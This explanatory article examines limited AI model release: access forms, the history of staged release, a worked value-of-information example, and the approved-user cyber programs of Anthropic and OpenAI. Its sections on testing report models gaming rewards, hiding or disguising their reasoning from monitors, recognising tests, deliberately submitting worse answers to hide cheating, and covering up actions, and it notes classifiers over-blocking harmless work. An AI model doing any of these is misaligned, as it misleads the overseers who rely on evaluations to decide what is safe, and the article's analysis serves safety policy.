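# Limited release of AI models: approved-user access and product-only release under uncertainty about safety

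## What lies between releasing a model and withholding it?

Limited release gives people outside an AI company some use of a model without opening it to everyone. A developer unsure whether a model is safe can let approved users work with it under set conditions, or sell products that run on the model without giving customers direct access to it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried an early form of this with a text generator in 2019. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited some of their most capable systems for cybersecurity work to approved customers.

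Some of their staff wanted to go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, largely anonymous, who had two technical worries. First, developers improve models through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding that reasoning or writing a cover story for whoever was checking. If they are right, developers are basing release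 decisions on tests that the model may be gaming.

Staff debated what to do instead. The companies could stop releasing frontier models (the most capable of their time) and keep them for internal use. They could give outsiders the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Some people wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others thought the control problem could be fixed. A spokesperson for OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and one for Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Mills reported no decision, so the article is better evidence of staff opinion than of either company's plans. Eight days later, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Patel (2026) argued nearly the opposite, that no model should help build its successor until the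 public has been able to use it for at least 90 days.

### What a developer can hand over

A model is a computer program that answers requests using patterns learned from data. Those patterns are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers kept in files. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. Many companies therefore keep the weights on their own servers and offer an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers.

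A product adds another layer between the user and the model. In a coding assistant or a document search tool, the product's software can write the request to the model and choose how much of the answer the user sees. Safeguards, which block or detect harmful use, can be added at any of these layers. The model can be trained to refuse some requests, filters can screen requests and answers, and staff can watch accounts for signs of misuse.

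Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which does practical work on the right computer. A middle ground between releasing and withholding a model is possible because a developer can give people limited use of the tool without giving them the information.

### Six forms of access

The table runs from the most open form to the most closed.

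| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Download, run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | Nothing, for copies already out |
| General availability | Send requests of their own, after accepting the terms and paying | Requests, answers and account details | Access and safeguards, for one user or for all |
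| Controlled-environment release | Send requests if the developer has approved them, under its conditions | The same, plus who the user is and the declared purpose | Any approval it has given |
| Tool-only release | Use a product for set tasks | Whatever passes through the product | Any function of the product, or the product itself |
| Output-only release | Use the results the developer publishes | Every run, since its own staff carry them out | Future runs, but not published results |
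| Internal deployment | Nothing | Whatever it records of its own staff's use | Any use, at any time |

The request "find flaws in this program" shows what these differences mean in practice. Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, because the person who maintains a program needs the answer to repair it and an intruder can use it to break in. Suppose the request comes from a programmer who maintains a hospital's appointment system.

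**Open weights.** The programmer downloads the model and runs the request on the hospital's own machines, where the developer cannot see it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more, although some much smaller models run on a personal computer. If the model refuses the request, a skilled user can retrain it to comply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a large Llama 2 model. An intruder can do the same, and the developer cannot monitor, slow, correct or withdraw a copy that somebody else holds. The developer's safety tests also lose much of their value, because they covered the original model and not the altered versions.

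**General availability.** The programmer opens an account and sends the code through the API. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 this way, and says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to open the model to all users. Such safeguards may allow a request for ordinary debugging but block one for a working attack. The developer can limit how many requests an account sends, close the account, or tighten a filter for everyone the next day, but it cannot take back an answer. Shevlane also warns of model stealing, in which a user collects a model's answers and trains a new model on them, and suggests request quotas as one check. The hospital's own worry is that its code now passes through another company's servers.

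Under **controlled-environment release**, the hospital applies for access and the developer decides whether to approve it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is released this way and has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) described the previous pair as one model with different levels of safeguards. With approval, the programmer can therefore get an answer that the public version would block. OpenAI also began with a small number of approved customers when it launched GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes this limit to the risk that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

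Solaiman (2023) observes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that approval is an imperfect barrier, because a developer cannot fully tell whether an approved user is sharing a screen or a password. The barrier is even weaker if approved users receive the weights. In February 2023, Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case. The weights leaked online about a week after requests opened, according to Brammer (2023) in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*. Letting approved users download a model is not controlled-environment release, which requires the developer to be able to record use and revoke access.

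With **tool-only release**, the programmer connects the appointment system to a code-scanning product and starts a scan. The product sends the code to the model with its own instructions, then returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. It has no field for typing other instructions, such as a request to write an attack. The developer can remove a function from the product if people abuse it. This approach restricts the model to certain tasks, but those tasks can still help an attacker. Unless the product checks who owns the code, an intruder with a copy of the hospital's program can scan it too.

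Companies sell general chatbots as products, but these count as general availability rather than tool-only release because users can write requests on almost any subject. OpenAI made a similar distinction in the early days of GPT-3, a text model it offered through an API from 2020. Shevlane reports that the company wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on the model, but would probably have accepted one that answered only questions about mathematics.

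**Output-only release.** The developer, rather than the programmer, chooses which programs to examine. It runs the model itself and sends the maintainers a repair. The hospital benefits only if someone at the AI company thinks of its appointment system. This form suits work whose results are useful to many people. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19 before it had built any interface for them to use. In November 2026, as Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician using an unreleased research version of Claude presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can study the proof without access to the model. Results can also do harm, since a published description of an unrepaired flaw helps an intruder as much as it helps the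 hospital.

**Internal deployment.** Only the company's staff can use the model, perhaps to check the company's own code. Outside programmers may not even know that it exists. The forum post *Staged release* distinguishes "deployment," which includes use inside the laboratory, from "release," which requires use by outsiders, though people often use the words interchangeably. A company can therefore use a model for months without releasing it. The company can stop using the model at any time, but code that the model has already written stays in the company's systems until someone removes it.

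A model can also have more than one form of access at a time. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable and to approved organisations as Mythos, and a developer can use a model internally alongside any other form of access. Toh and Jain distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability, and on what terms. Limited release addresses only the second and does not by itself make the model less capable.

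"Controlled-environment release" and "tool-only release" are descriptive names, and companies often use their own. Anthropic wrote about "trusted access programs" in September 2026 and about its Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs in November. OpenAI runs a security project called Daybreak. In August 2026 TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described the project's new Blue and Red tiers for defensive work, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes widening access to "trusted defenders". Other companies may call much the same thing a limited preview. None of these labels has a fixed meaning, so it helps to check who can get approval, what the developer records and how it can end access.

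### How the idea developed

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, in February 2019. It had trained four versions but released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (roughly, the numbers in a model's weights). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November, an approach it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, presents the nine months as time to study each version before releasing a larger one. Four outside institutions joined the research, including Cornell University, which studied how readily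 people fall for machine-written disinformation. Each worked under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use, through a secure interface to the larger models, or both.

It's hard to say what delaying GPT-2's full release achieved. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but no direct misuse, though it conceded that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, but that the precedent might be valuable. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, which quotes Huyen, recounts that the industry then settled on releasing models with safeguards, until Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026. The term "staged release"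 has since become vaguer. *Staged release* notes that for a model behind an API, it can mean starting with a weaker version, fewer users or some functions switched off.

Structured access, Shevlane's 2022 term for controlled, arm's-length use of a model, needs two kinds of control: one on how people use the model, and one that prevents them from modifying or reproducing it to escape the first. With GPT-3, for instance, OpenAI allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce those rules because the model stayed on its servers. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI controlled which files people received but not what they did with them. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were also worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane's other example of withholding information is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published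 without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers could be offensive. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot.

Solaiman's 2023 gradient divides the choices into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted, API or downloadable access, a developer can admit everyone or only selected users. The gradient has no separate level for a model that reaches the public only inside a product for set tasks, or only through its results, though Solaiman notes that the public may encounter fully closed systems through commercial applications. Brammer's version, from the same year, has seven levels and matches them to risks. On Brammer's assessment, malicious use becomes more likely as access widens, while the risk of reinforcing bias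 goes up and down. Those findings rest partly on the judgement of an expert working group, since data were scarce.

By 2025 Solaiman had come to think that the question of release was too narrow. *Beyond Release*, which she wrote with six co-authors, distinguishes making a model available from making it accessible. Accessibility depends on what the model costs to run, how much skill it takes to use, and how useful it is once running. A university group may be unable to afford the $200,000 of processors needed to run some open-weight models, while a closed model with a simple chat window can serve millions of people, including would-be criminals who couldn't have set one up themselves. For a developer considering tool-only release, the design of the product therefore matters as much as the decision to keep the weights. If the developer withheld the model but released a one-click scanner for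 security flaws, it would still give people with no security training one of the model's most sensitive abilities.

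## When does uncertainty about safety favour a limited release?

Developers test a model before they decide who can use it, but the tests leave considerable doubt about whether it is safe. Developers acknowledge this in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Without that doubt, they could release safe models to everyone and withhold the rest. A limited release makes sense when it can reduce the doubt, or the possible harm, enough to justify the lost use.

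In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. The model's *System Card* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It also reported that Anthropic's judgements of the model's abilities relied increasingly on subjective assessment, and that the company had discovered oversights late in the process. Those oversights had put Anthropic at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of placing too much trust in the model's written reasoning. The company was not confident that it had found every problem of this kind.

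### What tests miss

A test result shows only the minimum a model can do, because a model that fails to break into a network in the time allowed might succeed with a longer attempt. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview several simulated networks to attack. It completed one that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on another that imitated industrial equipment. According to Anthropic, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the failure does not show that it lacks the ability.

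Long, unsupervised work is also hard to reproduce in tests. Anthropic delayed wide internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen sets of checks. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. In a retrospective, Anthropic found that its automated tester could not easily imitate very long sessions, and that the worst behaviour was so rare that finding it would have taken many such sessions. The short deadline had also led testers to focus on blatant failures, and the small group had tried a narrower range of tasks than the wider staff later did. Any developer that admits fewer people to prevent misuse will also see fewer kinds of use.

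OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited use of an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods exposed failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions, then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is good evidence that restricted use can reveal problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient, because the replay covered situations the company already knew about.

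### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model may recognise a test without saying so in writing, so Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity. It found such signs for Mythos Preview in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour.

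Later evidence is less reassuring. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal activity, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November the figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

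The 43% and the 29% measure different things. The April figure counted transcripts in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The November figure is stricter, counting only those in which a second AI model, acting as judge, linked that awareness to a concrete choice. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will make the results too reassuring, while one that goes along with a harmful request because it thinks the situation is fake will make them too alarming. A reader of the system card cannot correct for either effect without knowing which is larger.

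A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic used another model to screen 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that looked most suspicious. In one, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers by cheating, then submitted less accurate ones to avoid suspicion. Deliberately submitting worse answers makes a score misleading whether the model is trying to hide cheating, as it was here, or its ability.

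OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model could underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI has not shown that Astra evades monitoring unprompted, and in its other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, when OpenAI finds nothing incriminating in the model's written reasoning, it can rely on that result less than it could before. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

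### Tests at the top of their scale

When a model gets almost everything right on a test, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public collection, on all ten attempts. It also passed nearly all the thresholds in a set of automated AI research tasks. Failing those tasks was evidence that a model could not greatly accelerate AI research, but passing them does not prove that it can, so the results leave the question open.

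Anthropic turned to less exact evidence. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Technical staff estimated, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since research also depends on computing power for experiments. It also found that its models had started to improve more quickly, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on where it divided the record. It attributed the change to human research, but could not publish the details. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold for automated research, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

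Later cards have the same difficulty. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation on a test of automated influence campaigns. The company cautioned that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the risk ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz also asks what higher score on the biology tests would have led to a different decision.

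Mowshowitz still thinks most of the decisions are good, and he tentatively accepts Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models as "low" (in April it was "very low"). But he disagrees with the company about AI research, citing an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was already making this work about 1.9 times as fast inside Anthropic. Two informed readers can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they have much the same evidence.

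### Irreversibility and the value of information

Uncertainty about safety favours a limited release partly because an open release cannot be fully undone. Doubt alone would not be enough, since a developer might reasonably guess that the model is fine. A developer can widen a limited release at any time, but closing an account after an open release does not reverse a cyberattack. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that it would be strange to respond to serious uncertainty about a deployment by going ahead anyway, and even stranger when nobody can undo the deployment.

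The value of information is how much a decision improves because someone learned something before making it. Information has this value only if it could change what the developer does. If a company would release the model on the same date and in the same form whatever it found during a trial period, the trial has no information value.

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off against the cost of waiting. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company. Suppose that open release produces 1 unit of benefit a month for 12 months. There is a probability *p* that the model has a dangerous flaw, in which case open release causes 100 units of harm. The expected value of open release is:

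12 − 100*p*

The alternative is a limited phase of three months, which yields 0.3 a month and does no harm. If the model has the flaw, the phase finds it with probability 0.6, and the developer then withholds the model. Otherwise the developer opens access for the remaining nine months. The phase itself yields 0.9, and there are three ways the rest of the year can go:

- The model has no flaw (probability 1 − *p*), and open release yields another 9.
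- The model has the flaw and the phase finds it (probability 0.6*p*), so the remaining months yield nothing.
- The model has the flaw and the phase misses it (probability 0.4*p*), so the remaining months yield 9 − 100, or −91.

The expected value of limiting first is therefore:

0.9 + 9(1 − *p*) − 91(0.4*p*) = 9.9 − 45.4*p*

Limiting access first is better when 9.9 − 45.4*p* is greater than 12 − 100*p*. That simplifies to 54.6*p* > 2.1, or *p* above about 3.8%. On these numbers, a developer that sees a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw should limit access first, even though the model is probably safe.

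More simply, the threshold is what the developer gives up during the limited phase divided by what the phase saves, on average, when the flaw exists. The developer gives up 0.7 a month for three months, or 2.1 in total. Finding the flaw saves 91, which is the 100 of harm avoided minus the 9 of benefit lost by withholding the model.

| What the limited phase achieves | Average saving if the flaw exists | Limiting wins when *p* exceeds |
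|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw 60% of the time | 0.6 × 91 = 54.6 | 2.1 ÷ 54.6, about 3.8% |
| Finds the flaw 10% of the time | 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 | 2.1 ÷ 9.1, about 23% |
| Finds nothing, but repairs cut the harm to 80 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 2.1 ÷ 20, or 10.5% |
| Finds nothing and repairs nothing | 0 | Never |

In the repair case, the developer learns nothing about the model, but other people use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help someone attack. Limiting the release then yields 9.9 − 80*p*. The last row shows that a delay before release is worthwhile only if someone learns or repairs something during it. Otherwise the same harm happens three months later, and the developer loses 2.1.

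The figure of 100 for harm assumes that the release can't be reversed. If the developer could withdraw a faulty model quickly enough to limit the harm to 10, finding the flaw in advance would save only 1. The limited phase would then not be justified even if the model were certain to have a flaw, because it would save 0.6 on average and cost 2.1.

The table compares only two plans, and sometimes a third is better. At a probability of 23%, open release and a limited phase with a 10% chance of finding the flaw both have an expected value of about −11, so the developer should not plan an open release at all. It could instead keep access limited for the full year, which on the example's assumptions yields 3.6 with no harm and beats immediate open release whenever *p* is above 8.4%. A high enough risk can therefore justify restricting a model indefinitely, even if the developer learns nothing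 in that time. A developer that does this has decided against open release and should not present the restriction as a short delay.

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview looks more like the repair case than a search for an unknown flaw. Anthropic restricted access largely because it already knew that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The restriction gave its partners time to repair their software, though Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it. OpenAI, by contrast, broadly released Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its risk framework, with stronger safeguards. In the terms of the example, OpenAI judged that it had already reduced the risk so far that waiting would gain little.

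### The case for learning from wide use

OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI models makes AI safer. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. That view favoured treating each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it sees learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. Under this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, developers find out how people misuse a model, society has time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner.

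This argument is a strong objection to the worked example, which counts only one model. Suppose the developer would learn something worth 1 unit to its next model from wide use in the first three months, but not from limited use. The loss from limiting the release then rises from 2.1 to 3.1 units, and the threshold rises from 3.8% to 5.7%.

Wide use is also more likely to expose rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If a behaviour occurs once in a million sessions, a pilot of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including at least one case, while three million sessions have about a 95% chance. Anthropic's own pilots fit this pattern, with a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of the model and no reports of serious ones from a small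 pilot with outside partners.

However, a model can be used heavily without being released to the public. Anthropic's incidents came from its own staff, who used the model heavily under monitoring. A few large organisations could produce millions of sessions between them, and a developer that records those sessions may learn more than from a much larger public it observes less closely. But approved users cannot show how criminals would use the model, because the developer has tried to keep criminals out. Limited release is therefore better suited to finding faults in the model's own behaviour than to predicting misuse.

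Fortune (2025) also reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its own history. GPT-2 is an awkward example of the approach OpenAI says it left behind, since its staged release is close to what the company now recommends. Mowshowitz argues that critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to release the full model for download at once, when nobody knew what effect it would have. The effect turned out to be very small, but OpenAI released the model in stages to find that out while it could still stop.

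Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for the models of the time, provided developers use it partly to work out when to stop. His larger disagreement is over whether progress is smooth. If a new model differs sharply from the last one, safeguards that worked before may fail without warning. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when developers deploy models very often, which keeps each step small. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a bigger step than most. The case for a limited first phase over learning from wide use is strongest for models like that.

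The two positions are closer than they seem. In the same post, OpenAI says that if risks become unacceptable, it may limit models to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. By July 2026, OpenAI was using "iterative deployment" to describe starting with limited access and widening it after repairs. The remaining disagreement is about how wide the first release should be.

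### Can uncertainty justify any delay?

No test removes all doubt, so a developer could always cite doubt as a reason to wait. The worked example gives this worry some support. If the possible harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 3.8% to about 0.35%, and few developers could honestly claim a risk below that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. This argument is about building a system, whereas a limited release happens after the system exists. A limited release can reduce the danger from outside users, but the developer still has the model.

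For less extreme harms, the reasoning that supports a first delay also limits how many more are justified. In the original example, the model has a 10% chance of a flaw. If a phase that would have found the flaw 60% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4.3% (0.04 ÷ 0.94). A second phase, equally good at finding what remains, would then gain 2.4 and lose 2.1, so it is barely worthwhile. If that also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.7%. A third phase would gain only 1.0, so the developer should open access.

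Those figures assume that each phase uses some new way of looking for flaws. If the second phase mostly repeats the first phase's checks and has only a 10% chance of finding a flaw they missed, it is worth 0.4, and the developer should stop after the first phase. If the possible harm were 1,000, the same calculation would favour keeping the model limited for the whole year. The objection that uncertainty can justify any delay therefore holds for extreme harms but not for most others. A developer that cites an extreme harm to justify a limited release needs to explain why that harm is plausible.

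Nobody can measure *p* with much precision, partly because the tests have weaknesses. But a developer can state what it hopes to find or repair, how likely it is to succeed, and what result would lead it to widen access. Anthropic did the first in April, when it said it planned to use its findings from Mythos Preview to develop safeguards for later models that everyone could use. By November it judged such safeguards strong enough to open Fable 5.2 to everyone.

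## How is a model released only to approved users?

When Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to everyone, it kept Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, for customers it had checked and approved.

### What happens to a request that Fable blocks?

Fable relies on classifiers, separate AI programs that check for dangerous content. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the first public version, in June 2026. At launch, when a request set off a classifier, some of Anthropic's apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answered instead. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the newsletter Natural20. Software that used the API received a blocked response by default, and its developer had to write code to try another model.

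The safeguards covered more than hacking and biology. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 also blocked requests related to distillation (the technique behind model stealing) and gave worse answers about building cutting-edge AI, which users can miss more easily than refusals. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers who learned that the system would send some of their questions to an older model.

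Anthropic had deliberately made the biology classifier very broad. A narrower one needed more research, which Anthropic estimated would have delayed general access by weeks or months, so it released the model first and rewrote the classifier's rules afterwards with advice from outside experts. The vendor IntuitionLabs reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the substitute model by roughly 85%. Most of the earlier interruptions were therefore avoidable, although users could use the model for everything else in the meantime.

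In cybersecurity, by contrast, false alarms increased for a time. Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier, added when it redeployed Fable 5, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The safeguards still affected performance in September. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test with no cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic could attribute the gap to the safeguards because the two models differ only in those. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the substitute model, the weaker one that handles risky requests. Sending these requests to a weaker model reduces the danger, but that model needs good safeguards too.

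### How does someone get approval for Mythos?

A security professional whose work Fable keeps blocking can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, described three tiers at the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
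| Red Team Access | Practice attacks with the owner's permission, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer under high demand |
| Specialized Access | Practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

**Permitted purposes.** The developer first decides which uses to allow. Suppose the hospital programmer from the earlier example has found a possible flaw in the appointment system and wants to confirm that an intruder could use it. Defense Access covers that work, but the hospital needs Red Team Access if it wants its own team to stage a full break-in. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data or interference in elections.

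**Identity and need.** An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers, and can show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

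Anthropic may still reject an application from a genuine security firm. According to an October version of the guide, it also considers the laws where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Members of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the earlier Mythos Preview, move into that tier without a new review for current models.

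**Security conditions.** The hospital must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Software enforces some of these rules. A workspace in the Claude Console, where customers manage API access, stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies largely on the customer's own statement.

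**Contract terms.** By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use Mythos for clients must register each service separately. Its staff may run the model and deliver a finished report, but the client cannot send requests or see the raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that restrict customers in the same way, but not yet for products that let customers write their own requests. If a firm serves customers without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

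Approved users reach Mythos through Anthropic's own services or through cloud companies, and they do not receive the weights. Anthropic normally requires that people be able to review automated safety warnings, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, does not yet support that review. For now, Anthropic allows the program on Bedrock only for organisations that already have an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules.

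Approval relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards for the customer's tier and leaves the biology safeguards in place. On most products, it has no effect until an administrator assigns it to particular staff or projects. But Team plans, which are designed for smaller groups, give the access to everyone on the plan. Approved users may still get some refusals for permitted work.

**Recording and review.** Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that the retention period for both models was 30 days in June. Exempt organisations can use the program for internal work without this retention, which protects confidential code but leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if something goes wrong.

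The most important limit on volume is the number of approved users. If an organisation using the Console exceeds its number for one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. Some subscriptions also have weekly usage allowances, but these are the same for Mythos and Fable. The price is also the same for both. Anthropic set it in November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). Since anyone can use Fable, neither the allowances nor the price looks like a safety measure specific to Mythos.

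**Withdrawal.** Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and can reapply after seven days.

**Admitting more users.** Anthropic widened access in steps, starting with the organisations in Project Glasswing. When it expanded that project, it prioritised providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. In August, SecurityWeek reported that the Cyber Verification Program would first relax more safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models and offer Mythos-class access later. By October, individuals could apply too. Anthropic could admit these users before solving the harder problem of protecting a public version.

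The Life Sciences Verification Program is a similar program for biomedical research. IntuitionLabs described it as invite-only in September, but by November Anthropic was inviting organisations to apply and said it had recently expanded the program. A hospital with cybersecurity approval would still need separate approval through this program if its researchers wanted fewer biology safeguards.

### How does OpenAI's approach differ?

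OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for everyday defence, and its Red tier is for advanced security testing. As with Anthropic's program, individuals can apply only for the lower tier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey protected by a physical device or return to ordinary access.

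The two companies remove refusals differently. Anthropic changes the safeguards around Mythos according to the customer's tier. OpenAI also offers separate Cyber models, which it has trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows why the company thought these models were necessary. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was protected by both external filters and refusals learned in training, and Blue removed only the filters.

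OpenAI tested how often each version would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual filters and 2.0% with Blue access, so removing the filters made almost no difference on requests this advanced. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An earlier Cyber model, which security researchers had criticized for its persistent refusals, completed 57.3%. The test did not measure how much Blue access helps with the ordinary defensive work OpenAI recommends it for.

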